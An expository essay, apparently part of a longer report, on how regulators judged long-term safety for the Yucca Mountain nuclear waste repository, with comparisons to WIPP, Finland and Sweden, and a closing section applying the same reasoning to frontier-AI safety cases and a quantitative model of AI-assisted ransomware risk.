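The new model estimated that more water enters the ground than the old one did. DOE then cut the new model's average from 39 mm a year to 21 mm by giving the most weight to the versions that best matched underground measurements of temperature and chloride. This is a sensible use of data, but also the kind of forced fit that Oreskes and colleagues describe. Once DOE has used the measurements to adjust the model, a match between the two is no longer an independent test.

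The repeat work therefore left uncertain how much water enters the mountain, but it gave DOE records it could defend and suggested that the original estimates had been, if anything, too low.

### Five years of corrosion

The water matters less to the dose than the Alloy 22 that is meant to keep it out. DOE based its rate of general corrosion mainly on small samples that Livermore had kept for about five years in tanks of hot, salty water. They lost less than 10 nanometres of thickness a year on average. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

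The outer shell of a waste package is about 25 mm thick. To last a million years, it can lose no more than

25 mm ÷ 1,000,000 years = 25 nanometres a year.

The measured rate is well below that, but applying it to a million years means extrapolating to 200,000 times the length of the test.

A rival model might predict that the alloy's protective film lasts 20,000 years and then breaks down. Both models predict the same loss of metal after five years, so the test cannot distinguish between them. The test is strong evidence against any model in which hot, salty water corrodes through the shell within a few centuries. Confidence about later times has to come from understanding why the film forms and what could destroy it.

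Outside evidence is scarce because manufacturers have made Alloy 22 only since the 1980s. One natural comparison is josephinite, a nickel-iron metal from Oregon that has survived for millions of years, but it lacks the chromium on which Alloy 22's film depends.

In January 2002 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal panel that checks DOE's science, called the technical basis for the repository's performance estimates "weak to moderate", according to a list of quotations published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS. DOE had several more years of data by the time it applied for a licence, but more laboratory time could not have much changed the ratio between the length of the tests and the period of up to a million years that the models had to cover.

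### Uranium in Mexico

A natural analogue is an old natural or archaeological site that scientists use as evidence of how materials behave over very long times. The best-known analogue for Yucca Mountain is the Nopal I uranium deposit at Peña Blanca, in Chihuahua, Mexico. The deposit is more than a million years old and lies in volcanic rock above the water table, in a dry climate and exposed to air, much as the waste would be. Its original ore was uraninite, a mineral close in composition to spent fuel.

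Most of the uraninite has turned into other uranium minerals. This fits Macfarlane's criticism that spent fuel breaks down where there is oxygen, which is one reason most countries plan to bury theirs below the water table. But researchers found that much of the uranium had stayed close by, in the new minerals or within tens of metres along cracks. That supports DOE's view that rock in such a place can hold uranium even after the original solid has gone.

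The deposit tests only part of the system, though over a useful length of time. It has no metal packages and produces little heat. It also provides little evidence about the nuclides that dominate DOE's dose estimates, because it never held waste-like amounts of technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Selection bias is another problem, because geologists find deposits that stayed in place more easily than those that water carried away.

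Other programmes use analogues too. Ialenti describes how Finland's repository developers cited 2,000-year-old Roman nails from Scotland, which had corroded only slightly, as evidence about how iron corrodes. Both the experts and their critics warned him against taking such comparisons too literally.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of performance assessment accept much of the philosophical argument but deny that it counts against a licence. *Performance assessments of nuclear waste repositories* (Ewing et al., 1999) is a dialogue between two sceptics and two proponents. The proponents agreed that the analysis is "unscientific", in the sense that it applies existing knowledge to a public decision rather than trying to discover anything new about nature. But they thought simple, scientifically acceptable models could still give regulators useful and objective input.

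On this view, DOE has to use cautious assumptions and several kinds of evidence to show that the dose would probably stay below a limit, but it doesn't have to forecast the dose. The Academy's committee warned in 1995 that the results of a compliance analysis are not accurate predictions of how a repository will behave. Kevin Crowley, who directed the National Research Council's radioactive waste board, said in *How safe is safe?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2002) that elected officials must decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

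A model that can't be verified can still be useful if its projected dose is far below the limit. If the projected peak is 2 mrem a year and the limit is 100, the repository complies whether the true figure is 1 or 10. Ewing's worry about telling a good repository from a bad one then applies only if the estimate could be more than 50 times too low.

But a bound can still be wrong if the model leaves out a process. An early modeler who didn't know that plutonium could move on colloids could not have allowed for it. It is also not always clear which assumption is cautious. A drip shield that stands for a long time keeps water off a package but leaves it more exposed to earthquake damage. Finding out which effect matters more requires running the model, so the answer depends on the model.

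Bjerstedt (2004), in *Yucca Mountain Nuclear Waste Containment Standard a Hot Topic*, supported geological disposal but wrote that geologists cannot confidently predict a repository's performance over 100,000 years or more. He blamed the programme for promising too much certainty, and thought several barriers should make up for what the models can't show.

### From the parts to the whole

A test of one part says something about the whole only if the other parts, and the connections between them, are also right. Suppose each of the eight main components of DOE's model has a 95% chance of being good enough, independently of the rest. The chance that all eight are is

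0.95^8 ≈ 66%.

That may be too pessimistic, because DOE's margin could absorb some errors, or too optimistic, because the calculation leaves out anything outside the eight. The 95% is invented, and no test at Yucca Mountain could determine the real figure.

The parts also differ in how well scientists can test them. They could drill into the rock, date its water and study what had happened there over millions of years, but they had only a few years of data on Alloy 22, the metal on the outside of the waste packages. Yet DOE's result depends most on these packages, the component with the shortest record. Estimates of the water flow rose tenfold or more without pushing the final dose near the limit, largely because the model kept most of the packages intact.

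The tests are better at ruling things out. They ended the belief that hardly any water reaches the repository, and they make very rapid corrosion in the tested waters unlikely. They do not rule out a large range of slower failures that would look the same today.

### Monitoring before closure

The defenders also rely on the monitoring that the NRC requires until closure. DOE must report any significant difference from what it assumed. It must also keep the waste retrievable for at least 50 years after it starts putting packages in the tunnels, so that operators could remove them if something went wrong in that time.

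Shrader-Frechette argued that waste can't be both easy to monitor and completely isolated. Conditions in the open tunnels would also differ from those after closure, because DOE planned to ventilate the tunnels while they were open, which removes heat and moisture, and to install the drip shields only at the end of that period. It planned to let one test tunnel run hotter to better match conditions after closure.

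Monitoring could expose some errors quickly. DOE's median estimate was 0.4 packages with serious hidden defects in every 10,000, so finding five would show that something was badly wrong. But DOE expected no package to open through general corrosion for hundreds of thousands of years. If inspectors found every package intact in 2133, that would fit DOE's model and a model in which the packages fail in year 5,000 equally well.

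## How compliance was to be judged, at Yucca Mountain and elsewhere

DOE had to persuade the NRC to rely on a model that nobody could fully test, so the rules needed a standard of proof as well as a limit on doses. For the period after closure, the standard was "reasonable expectation".

### Less than proof

The phrase comes from the EPA's 1985 rule, in which the agency wrote that proof of a repository's future performance "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". In its 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain, the EPA defined reasonable expectation to mean that the NRC is satisfied, on the full record before it, that the repository will comply. It gave the standard four characteristics:

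- it requires less than absolute proof, which nobody can attain for such long periods;
- it allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections;
- it does not let an analyst leave out important factors just because they are hard to quantify;
- it directs the analysis to the full range of defensible values, and not only to extreme ones.

The last characteristic was a response to a habit the EPA feared regulators might bring from reactor licensing. Suppose that the dose depends on three independent inputs, and a reviewer insists on a value for each that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. The chance that all three are really that bad is

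0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. An analysis built from such values describes a future that almost certainly won't happen, and a sound repository could fail it.

The definition contains no probability, such as 95%, that the NRC could check. The agency could confirm by arithmetic that DOE's mean dose was below the limit, but it then had to judge whether the evidence was good enough to believe the calculation. Two careful reviewers could disagree about the same five years of corrosion data.

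### Nevada's objection

The NRC requires "reasonable assurance" that a reactor will not endanger the public, a phrase the Supreme Court accepted in a 1961 case about a reactor near Detroit. At Yucca Mountain, the NRC kept that phrase for the decades when workers would be handling waste and adopted the EPA's phrase for the period after closure.

In the 2004 litigation, Nevada called the new standard vague and said the NRC had no good reason to abandon one familiar to the courts. The NRC's lawyers replied that there was "no consequential difference" between the two standards, and confirmed at oral argument that the two were the same in substance. Nevada welcomed this, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether they differed.

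The concession was of some use to Nevada, because the NRC could no longer easily excuse a weak case by saying that repositories faced a lower standard. But the evidence for a repository would still not be as good as the evidence for a reactor. A reactor's designers can point to decades of operating records from similar plants, while the evidence for a repository's distant future comes mostly from models.

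Nevada also complained that the NRC's rule required the agency only to "consider" whether the design complied before authorising construction. In theory, the NRC could have found that the repository would fail and still let DOE build it. The court never ruled on this point, because Nevada had not raised it while the NRC was writing the rule.

The court ruled against the state on barriers. The state wanted the NRC to make the rock the main barrier, or at least to require a set amount of protection from each barrier. The judges found that the law requires "a system of multiple barriers" and does not rank them. They accepted the NRC's explanation that estimates for a single barrier have many of the same uncertainties as estimates for the whole repository. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks separate tests are more certain, but a weaker one to Ewing and Macfarlane, who wanted separate tests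 because a single total can hide a weak part.

### The application and the attempt to withdraw it

DOE missed its legal deadline of 21 October 2002 to apply. It abandoned a plan to file in 2004, and the NRC accepted the application for review on 8 September 2008. Opponents could then file contentions, which are formal objections for a board of judges to decide at a hearing. The board admits a contention only if the party filing it shows a genuine dispute and supports its position with facts or expert opinion.

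The NRC's boards admitted over 300 contentions, more than in any other case in the agency's history, according to a court brief by the State of Nevada (2011). More than 200 were Nevada's own. An admitted contention is an objection that deserves an answer, whether or not it is correct.

On 3 March 2010 DOE, by then under President Obama, asked to withdraw the application "with prejudice", which would have prevented it from ever filing again. DOE considered the project unworkable and wanted to look for alternatives, but it told the board that it was not claiming the site was unsafe or the application flawed.

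South Carolina and Washington State, which hold large amounts of weapons waste, wanted the review to continue. Nevada supported DOE, arguing that it would be "extraordinary" to make an applicant try to prove a case that it preferred to drop. The board refused the request on 29 June 2010, reasoning that Congress had ordered DOE to apply and the NRC to decide on the merits, so DOE could not end the process by itself.

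The NRC's commissioners reviewed that ruling and announced in September 2011 that they had split two to two. The refusal therefore stood, but the commissioners told the board to wind up its work by the end of the month because money was running out. By then the staff had drafted much of their evaluation of safety after closure, and in July they had published its technical content without any conclusions on whether DOE had complied.

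### In re Aiken County

Aiken County in South Carolina, the two states and several others sued in the D.C. Circuit. The court dismissed their first suit in 2011 as premature. In a second suit, they argued that the NRC had missed its three-year deadline for a decision. The court waited about a year to see whether Congress would settle the matter. Congress did nothing, and in August 2013 the court ruled two to one for the challengers.

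The court issued a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a clear legal duty. The NRC still had at least $11.1 million that Congress had provided for the review, but argued that this was not enough to reach a decision and that Congress seemed unlikely to provide more. Judge Kavanaugh answered that an agency may stop when its money runs out, but not because it predicts that Congress won't provide more later. He added that neither the President nor an agency can ignore a statute because they disagree with its policy.

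Judge Garland dissented, arguing that the NRC would spend the money unpacking its boxes and packing them up again, and that courts should not order useless acts. He was right that $11 million was too little to produce a decision on the licence, but it paid for the staff to finish their safety evaluation, the nearest thing to an official verdict on DOE's demonstration.

### What the staff found

The NRC's staff published their volume on safety after closure in October 2014 and the last volumes in January 2015. They found a reasonable expectation that the repository would meet the limits on individual dose, the separate groundwater standard and the test involving a single borehole. They also found that DOE had described a working system of multiple barriers. But they recommended that the commissioners not authorise construction yet, because three requirements were still unmet.

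1. **Land.** DOE did not have permanent control of the site, which several federal agencies managed. Only Congress could set the land aside for the repository and protect it from other claims.
2. **Water.** DOE lacked the rights to the water it needed to build and run the place. Nevada's state engineer grants those rights and had refused them.
3. **The environmental statement.** It did not deal fully with contaminated groundwater. The staff wrote the missing supplement themselves and finished it in 2016.

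The staff could complete the third item themselves. Better science would not have resolved the other two, which depended on Congress and on a state that had opposed the repository for decades.

### The missing cross-examination

The staff's report is a nonbinding recommendation, and the 2014 finding has not been tested in a contested hearing. In such a hearing, the licensing board hears DOE's witnesses under oath, lets opponents question them, and decides whether DOE has met its burden of proof. The staff take part as a party and must defend their conclusions.

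The Yucca Mountain hearing could have mattered, because an earlier hearing, on a proposed storage site for spent fuel in Utah, forced the company to make a better argument than the one that had satisfied the NRC staff. In 2003 the licensing board rejected a conclusion the staff had supported, finding that the chance of a fighter jet crashing into the site was too high. The company then argued that a crash was very unlikely to break open a storage cask, and the board accepted this in 2005. The company got its licence but never built the site.

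Some arithmetic shows why 300 unanswered objections are a lot. If each had a 1% chance of exposing an error serious enough to defeat the application, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one such error would be

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If the chance were 0.1% each, it would be about 26%. Both inputs are invented, and the real objections overlap, so one answer could settle several. Some also concern law or transport rather than dose. DOE's estimate was so far below the limit that only a very large error would have changed the result. The staff's finding still deserves weight, because experienced reviewers spent years on it and ran their own calculation. But they relied on many of the same data and assumptions as DOE, and the people with the strongest motive to challenge those never got to question anyone.

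Restarting the hearing would now take much more than an order, partly because the NRC shut down the online library of nearly four million documents that the parties had used after the suspension. In 2017 the NRC set aside $100,000 of the roughly $634,000 it had left to explore replacing the library, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada outlines concerns on Yucca license restart*. Nevada's nuclear projects chief called the sum insufficient. The NRC had estimated that finishing the whole process would cost around $330 million.

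### Washington looks elsewhere

The White House now wants Congress to end Yucca Mountain's status as the only permitted site and to let DOE work with states that volunteer. Acharya (2026) reported in July, in *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan*, that lawmakers of both parties welcomed the plan but did not seem in a hurry to enact it. Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate energy committee, said he would "quite possibly" introduce legislation, but his counterpart in the House made no commitment.

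The Nevada senators' bill to block the site would also commission a study of other uses for it, according to Portuondo. Neither chamber appears to have passed this bill or the one from Nevada's House Democrats. Both will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Without waiting for Congress, DOE sought hosts for its new nuclear campuses and received 28 applications from 26 states (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). The five finalists agreed to take waste from around the country in return for federal help and jobs (Associated Press, *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage*, 2026). In early December DOE chose three of them, Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, to begin drafting host agreements (Patel, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*,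 2026). Idaho was not chosen, and its officials have been contacting the department (Erblat and Merzbach, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*, 2026).

A repository in one of these states would face different rules from Yucca Mountain. The million-year limit exists because Congress required the EPA's standard for Yucca Mountain to be consistent with the Academy's advice. Anywhere else, the EPA's general standard applies, and its limits on releases and individual doses end after 10,000 years. The NRC's general licensing rules still contain the separate tests that the agency dropped for Yucca Mountain. They set a minimum lifetime for the packages and require that groundwater take at least 1,000 years to travel from the disturbed rock to the accessible environment. When the NRC proposed in 1999 to drop such tests for Yucca Mountain, it wrote that they had failed to gain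 broad acceptance among specialists, as the D.C. Circuit noted.

Neither agency appears to have issued a new version of its general rules in 2025 or 2026, though the administration wants the NRC to change how it classifies nuclear waste, according to Acharya. Unless the EPA or Congress acts, a new site could be approved without meeting any limit for the period when DOE expected doses at Yucca Mountain to be highest.

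### Decisions that regulators did reach

Three other repositories got further. One holds weapons waste in New Mexico, and the other two are for spent fuel in Finland and Sweden.

| | Yucca Mountain | WIPP, New Mexico | Onkalo, Finland | Forsmark, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main numerical test | 15 mrem a year, then 100 | Releases over 10,000 years | 10 mrem a year at first | Yearly risk of 1 in a million |
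| Treatment of later times | Binding dose limit to a million years | None after 10,000 years | Limits on releases, then broader arguments | Risk as one indicator among several |
| Could local people refuse? | Nevada objected, and Congress overrode it | No | Yes | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Status in December 2026 | Undecided | Open since 1999 | Licensed but not yet operating | Under construction |

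### New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies about 2,150 feet underground in a thick bed of salt near Carlsbad. Salt slowly flows under pressure, so it should close around the drums and seal them in. The salt has survived for some 250 million years, which suggests that little water has passed through it. The waste gives off much less heat than spent fuel. The EPA certified the plant in May 1998, and DOE must by law apply for recertification every five years.

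The EPA judges WIPP by the release limits in its 1985 rule. DOE calculates a curve showing how likely each size of release is, repeats this for many samples of the uncertain inputs, and averages the curves. It must show with 95% statistical confidence that the average curve stays within the limits. The 95% covers only the error from using a finite number of samples, so it doesn't by itself make the test stricter than reasonable expectation. It doesn't account for a wrong assumption about salt that is built into every sample.

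If nobody disturbs the salt at WIPP, the model projects almost no releases, so the result depends mostly on people drilling for oil and gas. The EPA prescribed one borehole at Yucca Mountain, but at WIPP it requires DOE to assume that drilling continues at the region's average rate over the past hundred years. That rate was about 47 deep holes per square kilometre per 10,000 years in the original application and, after a drilling boom, about 99 in the 2019 application.

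The drilling rate assumed for the next 10,000 years had thus doubled in little more than two decades, though the plant still met the limits. DOE had to use the new rate in its analysis for recertification, whereas the rules for Yucca Mountain require it to assume that society stays as it was in 2008. Recertification can't establish the right drilling rate for the year 7000, but it does make DOE re-examine old assumptions.

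On 14 February 2014 a drum burst underground at WIPP. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter, and the mixture heated up until it broke the lid. More than 20 workers at WIPP took in small amounts of radioactive material, and a little escaped to the surface through leaks in the ventilation system. The plant did not accept waste for disposal again until January 2017.

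The accident happened fifteen years into operation, so it did not contradict the 10,000-year analysis, which begins after closure. But it does show a weakness in treating defects as independent. The error was made hundreds of miles away at Los Alamos, which had filled hundreds of other drums with similar mixtures, so one bad procedure had put all of them at risk. DOE's estimate of 0.4 defective packages in every 10,000 for Yucca Mountain would be much too low if a factory repeated one mistake on a whole production run.

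The EPA recertified the plant in 2017 and again in 2022. The accident led to new procedures and a settlement of about $74 million with New Mexico, which regulates the hazardous chemicals in the waste and so has some power over the site.

### Finland

In October 2026 the Finnish government gave the waste company Posiva a licence to operate Onkalo, the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, which it expects to continue doing until the 2120s. It can't start until the regulator, STUK, completes a final inspection.

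The canisters have an iron core and a copper shell. Posiva will surround them with clay, about 430 metres down in crystalline rock. The design is meant to keep the waste safe for at least 100,000 years and up to a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026).

For at least the first several thousand years, Finland limits the dose to the most exposed people to 10 mrem a year. After that, it limits how much of each nuclide may enter the surface environment per year. The limit is 0.1 gigabecquerels for iodine-129 and 3 gigabecquerels for technetium-99, where one gigabecquerel is a billion decays a second. As in the EPA's 1985 rule, each nuclide's release is divided by its limit, and the resulting fractions must add up to no more than 1.

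Posiva therefore doesn't have to specify where people will live or what they will eat in the year 200,000. The EPA tried to solve the same problem by defining fixed habits for a hypothetical person. The Finnish method makes it clearer that nobody can know these things, though officials still had to make assumptions about people when they chose the limits. Posiva can also average releases over up to 1,000 years, which could hide a short peak.

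Where models become too uncertain, STUK also expects simpler bounding calculations and comparisons with natural analogues. All of this, including the dose calculation, goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The government first asked STUK, the Finnish regulator, for its opinion by the end of 2023 and received it in August 2026. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Posiva has to submit an updated case for long-term safety within ten years of getting the licence. STUK's project manager said the update must use experience from the first years of operation. That experience will show how well Posiva can place canisters and clay, but no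 canister will be old enough to test the long-term claims.

### Sweden

The Swedish waste company SKB uses almost the same design at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. The yearly risk of cancer or serious hereditary harm to a representative person in the most exposed group must not exceed 1 in a million. Swedish regulators assume a risk of 7.3% per sievert, so the corresponding dose is

0.000001 ÷ 0.073 ≈ 0.000014 sieverts,

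or about 1.4 mrem a year. This is a tenth of the stricter limit at Yucca Mountain.

The regulator applies the figure less strictly to the later part of the million years. SKB must give a quantitative risk analysis for about the first 100,000 years, roughly one ice-age cycle. For later times, the official guidance advises against strictly comparing the calculated risk with the limit. Reviewers are to look at how the barriers would be working and treat the calculated risk as one indicator among others. SKB must also use the best available technique, so it can't stop improving the design merely because the modelled risk is low enough.

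This arguably gives the regulator too much freedom, because without a decisive number, opponents can't point to a definite limit that the applicant has exceeded. The EPA gave a similar reason for keeping a binding limit in American law. But a limit is also of little use to opponents who never get a hearing, and opponents in Sweden did get one.

SKB applied in 2011, and both the nuclear regulator and an environmental court examined the application. The court heard experts for several weeks in 2017. Some researchers argued that copper might corrode even in water without oxygen, which would undermine the case that the canisters would last hundreds of thousands of years. In January 2018 the regulator recommended approval, but the court, on much the same evidence, told the government not to approve the repository unless SKB could resolve five doubts about the copper, including pitting, cracking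 under stress and the effects of radiation.

SKB supplied more research in 2019, which satisfied the regulator, and the government approved the project in January 2022. The court issued the environmental permit in October 2024, and construction began in January 2025.

The court's review changed what SKB had to explain about the copper canisters, the barrier on which the whole design depends. The court did not prove that the canisters would fail, and scientists never fully settled their dispute. Nevada wanted to question DOE about Alloy 22 in much the same way.

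### Did the evidence or the politics decide?

Political decisions stopped the Yucca Mountain project. DOE tried to withdraw its licence application before the NRC's staff had reached a conclusion, and said that safety was not the reason. When the staff later published a favourable finding, Congress still provided no money for the hearing. A stronger demonstration of compliance would probably not have changed either decision, though a clear finding that the repository would exceed the limits might well have ended the project for good.

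The politics were partly a reaction to how the government had handled the evidence. Congress chose the site in 1987, before scientists had finished studying it. At the time, a DOE manager told senators that little groundwater would be available to dissolve the waste, and the State of Nevada later compared that testimony with the seepage figures in DOE's application. People who had no say in the choice had good reason to see each revision as an attempt to justify the site, even when the work behind it was honest.

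In Finland and Sweden, the host municipalities could reject a repository. Eurajoki, where Onkalo lies, accepted the Finnish one in 2000, long before the final safety review. Östhammar, which includes Forsmark, voted for the Swedish one in 2020, after the court had raised doubts about copper. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named both technical expertise and the stability of Finnish society as preconditions for the licence. Local consent kept both projects going long enough for regulators to finish their reviews. The evidence then influenced the timing and conditions of approval, at least in Sweden, where the court's doubts added several years.

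WIPP needed both local support and a regulator that could refuse to certify it. Many people in Carlsbad wanted the jobs, and Congress gave the EPA the power to refuse certification, which the agency never had to use.

None of these cases shows what a regulator would do if a repository with political support and billions already spent on it failed its safety review. The clearest rejection on technical grounds came much earlier, when little depended on the outcome. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE and the NRC, backed an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, as a repository site before it had finished investigating. Kansas geologists pointed to old oil and gas boreholes through the salt, and to a nearby salt company that had pumped water underground and couldn't account for it. The plan collapsed within about two years.

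DOE is now at a similarly early stage with its three candidate states. It is offering jobs and investment first, and this seems to be working. *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that pairing waste with new reactor projects is wearing down political resistance. If the rock in one of these states proves unsuitable, it will be much easier to say so before the state depends on the money.

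## How developers and governments now argue that an AI system will stay safe

A company about to release a new AI model has a problem like DOE's, because it must decide whether the model is safe enough before anyone can see how it behaves in use. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release, but millions of people then use them for things the testers never tried. Developers can't work out a model's behaviour from its design either, because nobody writes the rules it follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output fits the data, and developers can explain only a little of how the result works.

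DOE had to meet dose limits of 15 and 100 mrem a year, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no equivalent limit. Many developers instead publish safety frameworks. These company policies list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if its tests find one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that these tests measure what a model can do, not how much harm will probably follow. Without an estimate of the harm, nobody can tell whether the safeguards reduce it enough.

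### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that something is safe. Posiva had to submit one for its repository in Finland, and Britain's nuclear industry has used them since 1965. In 2024 two groups of researchers, one of them Clymer and colleagues, proposed safety cases for frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise both proposals in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divided a safety case into four parts and sketched an example.

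| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Defines "safe enough" | Less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Argument | Connects the evidence to the objective | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Supports each step of the argument | Test results, outsiders' attempts to make the model misbehave, experts' views on which abilities matter |
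| Scope | States where the argument holds | Public access through an online account, with monitoring, until the model improves by more than a stated margin |

The margin in the example covers a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, plus some extra training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case. An independent reviewer examines each case, and a company board or a regulator decides. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise.

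The example's objective is far too strict to test directly. Ten years without such a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that its yearly chance was below about 26%. Showing in the same way that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years without a disaster.

Nearly everything therefore depends on the argument. Experts list the ways the model could cause a disaster and choose an ability that each would require, and testers check that the model lacks those abilities. The conclusion fails if the experts miss a route to disaster or the tests miss an ability the model has. Nobody knows how to show that the chance of such a mistake is anywhere near as low as 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound.

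The argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe also fails once the model gains that ability. The developer must then argue that safeguards will prevent a catastrophe, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. They also report little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

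Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on them in 2024, and its researchers have since drafted templates. One is for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

### Arguing from tests at release

Feakins and colleagues come from safety engineering, the field that developed safety cases, and they mainly object that the AI versions start too late. Engineers in aerospace or nuclear power begin the case while designing a system and revise it until they retire the system. Most of the AI work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. It treats the model as safe because the developer has looked for problems and found none.

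Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are one step among many. For an AI model, the earlier decisions might include changing the training so that the model learns less about chemical and biological weapons. Managers might also consider the risks of a new kind of model, such as one whose reasoning people can't read, before anyone builds it.

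Both 2024 proposals justified safety cases partly by their use in other industries. If the AI version leaves out most of what those industries do, the industries' record no longer supports it. Feakins and colleagues cite as an example a published template that claims a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and then presents evidence without an argument for why it is enough.

Some of this is a matter of emphasis, because Buhl and colleagues mention that developers in some settings write the case before building the system and keep it up to date, and their definition allows this. It's less clear how much evidence about design would add. An engineer can calculate the load a part will bear from its shape and material, but an AI developer who filters the training data can expect the model to know less about weapons and still has to test the finished model to find out how much less. Touzet,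 Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe today's models as "grown" from data and computing power, with no blueprint of their internal logic. Starting earlier would probably improve a safety case, but much of the evidence would still come from tests.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which developers write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. They cite Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A team whose job is to argue that a model is safe may not look very hard for signs that it isn't.

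### A ransomware attack in numbers

Touzet and colleagues raise a different objection, that a safety case doesn't aim to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They want developers to build risk models first and use the results in their safety cases. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that develops such models, so they have a stake in whether developers do this.

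The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and resembles DOE's performance assessment. Analysts divide a harmful event into steps, estimate a probability for each, and combine them. Murray and colleagues, whose lead author is also at SaferAI, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The one they worked out most fully is a ransomware attack, in which a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its files, encrypts the originals and demands money. For each kind of attack,

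yearly damage = number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimated each factor for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI. For the number of gangs, they started from about 700 criminal groups and assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size. Of those, they took 40% to attack companies of this size, 40% of the remainder to both steal and encrypt files, and 29% of those to get in through flaws in software exposed to the internet:

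200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9,

which they rounded to 10, with a 90% range of 1 to 40. They put the number of attempts at 200 per gang per year, with a range of 75 to 500.

The chance of success depends on ten steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Most likely chance | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25 to 90% |
| Running malicious software | 50% | 20 to 90% |
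| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 25 to 90% |
| Finding the valuable systems and files | 85% | 70 to 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50 to 80% |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 75 to 95% |
| Staying in control of the software | 90% | 80 to 100% |
| Getting the data out | 85% | 70 to 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60 to 90% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 15 to 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the first nine steps gives about 6%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore carry out about 130 technically successful attacks a year, and about 38 of the victims would pay. This is a rough guide, because the full model uses the whole range for each factor. The low ends of the ranges for gangs and attempts give 75 attempts a year in total, and the high ends give 20,000.

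Some of the inputs also depend on each other. Murray and colleagues had three estimates for the number of attempts per gang: 150, 350 and 400. They based the first on how much work ten people can do. They got the other two by dividing the number of successes a gang achieves or needs by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 5%, those two estimates would double. They chose 200 partly because they trusted the first estimate more.

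### From test scores to damage

Murray and colleagues then relied on expert elicitation to estimate how much AI would change these figures. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that early AI risk models have to use elicitation because many of the risks have no precedent. It cites the NRC's use of elicitation for nuclear power plants as a model.

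Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts looked at tasks from two standard sets of hacking tests, one made up of puzzles from hacking competitions and the other of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each factor, the researchers asked what its value would be if criminals had an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, the ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts then discussed their answers at an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates.

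A computer combined the results by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. It repeated this many times. Like the volcanic study at Yucca Mountain, this method gives each expert equal weight and keeps their disagreements in the spread of the final results.

Small improvements at each step add up quickly. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the nine technical steps by a tenth, so that 60% became 66%, the overall chance would rise by a factor of

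1.1^9 ≈ 2.4.

Some of the experts' answers were inconsistent. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder. In the combined result, the average damage was higher than the damage in at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of it.

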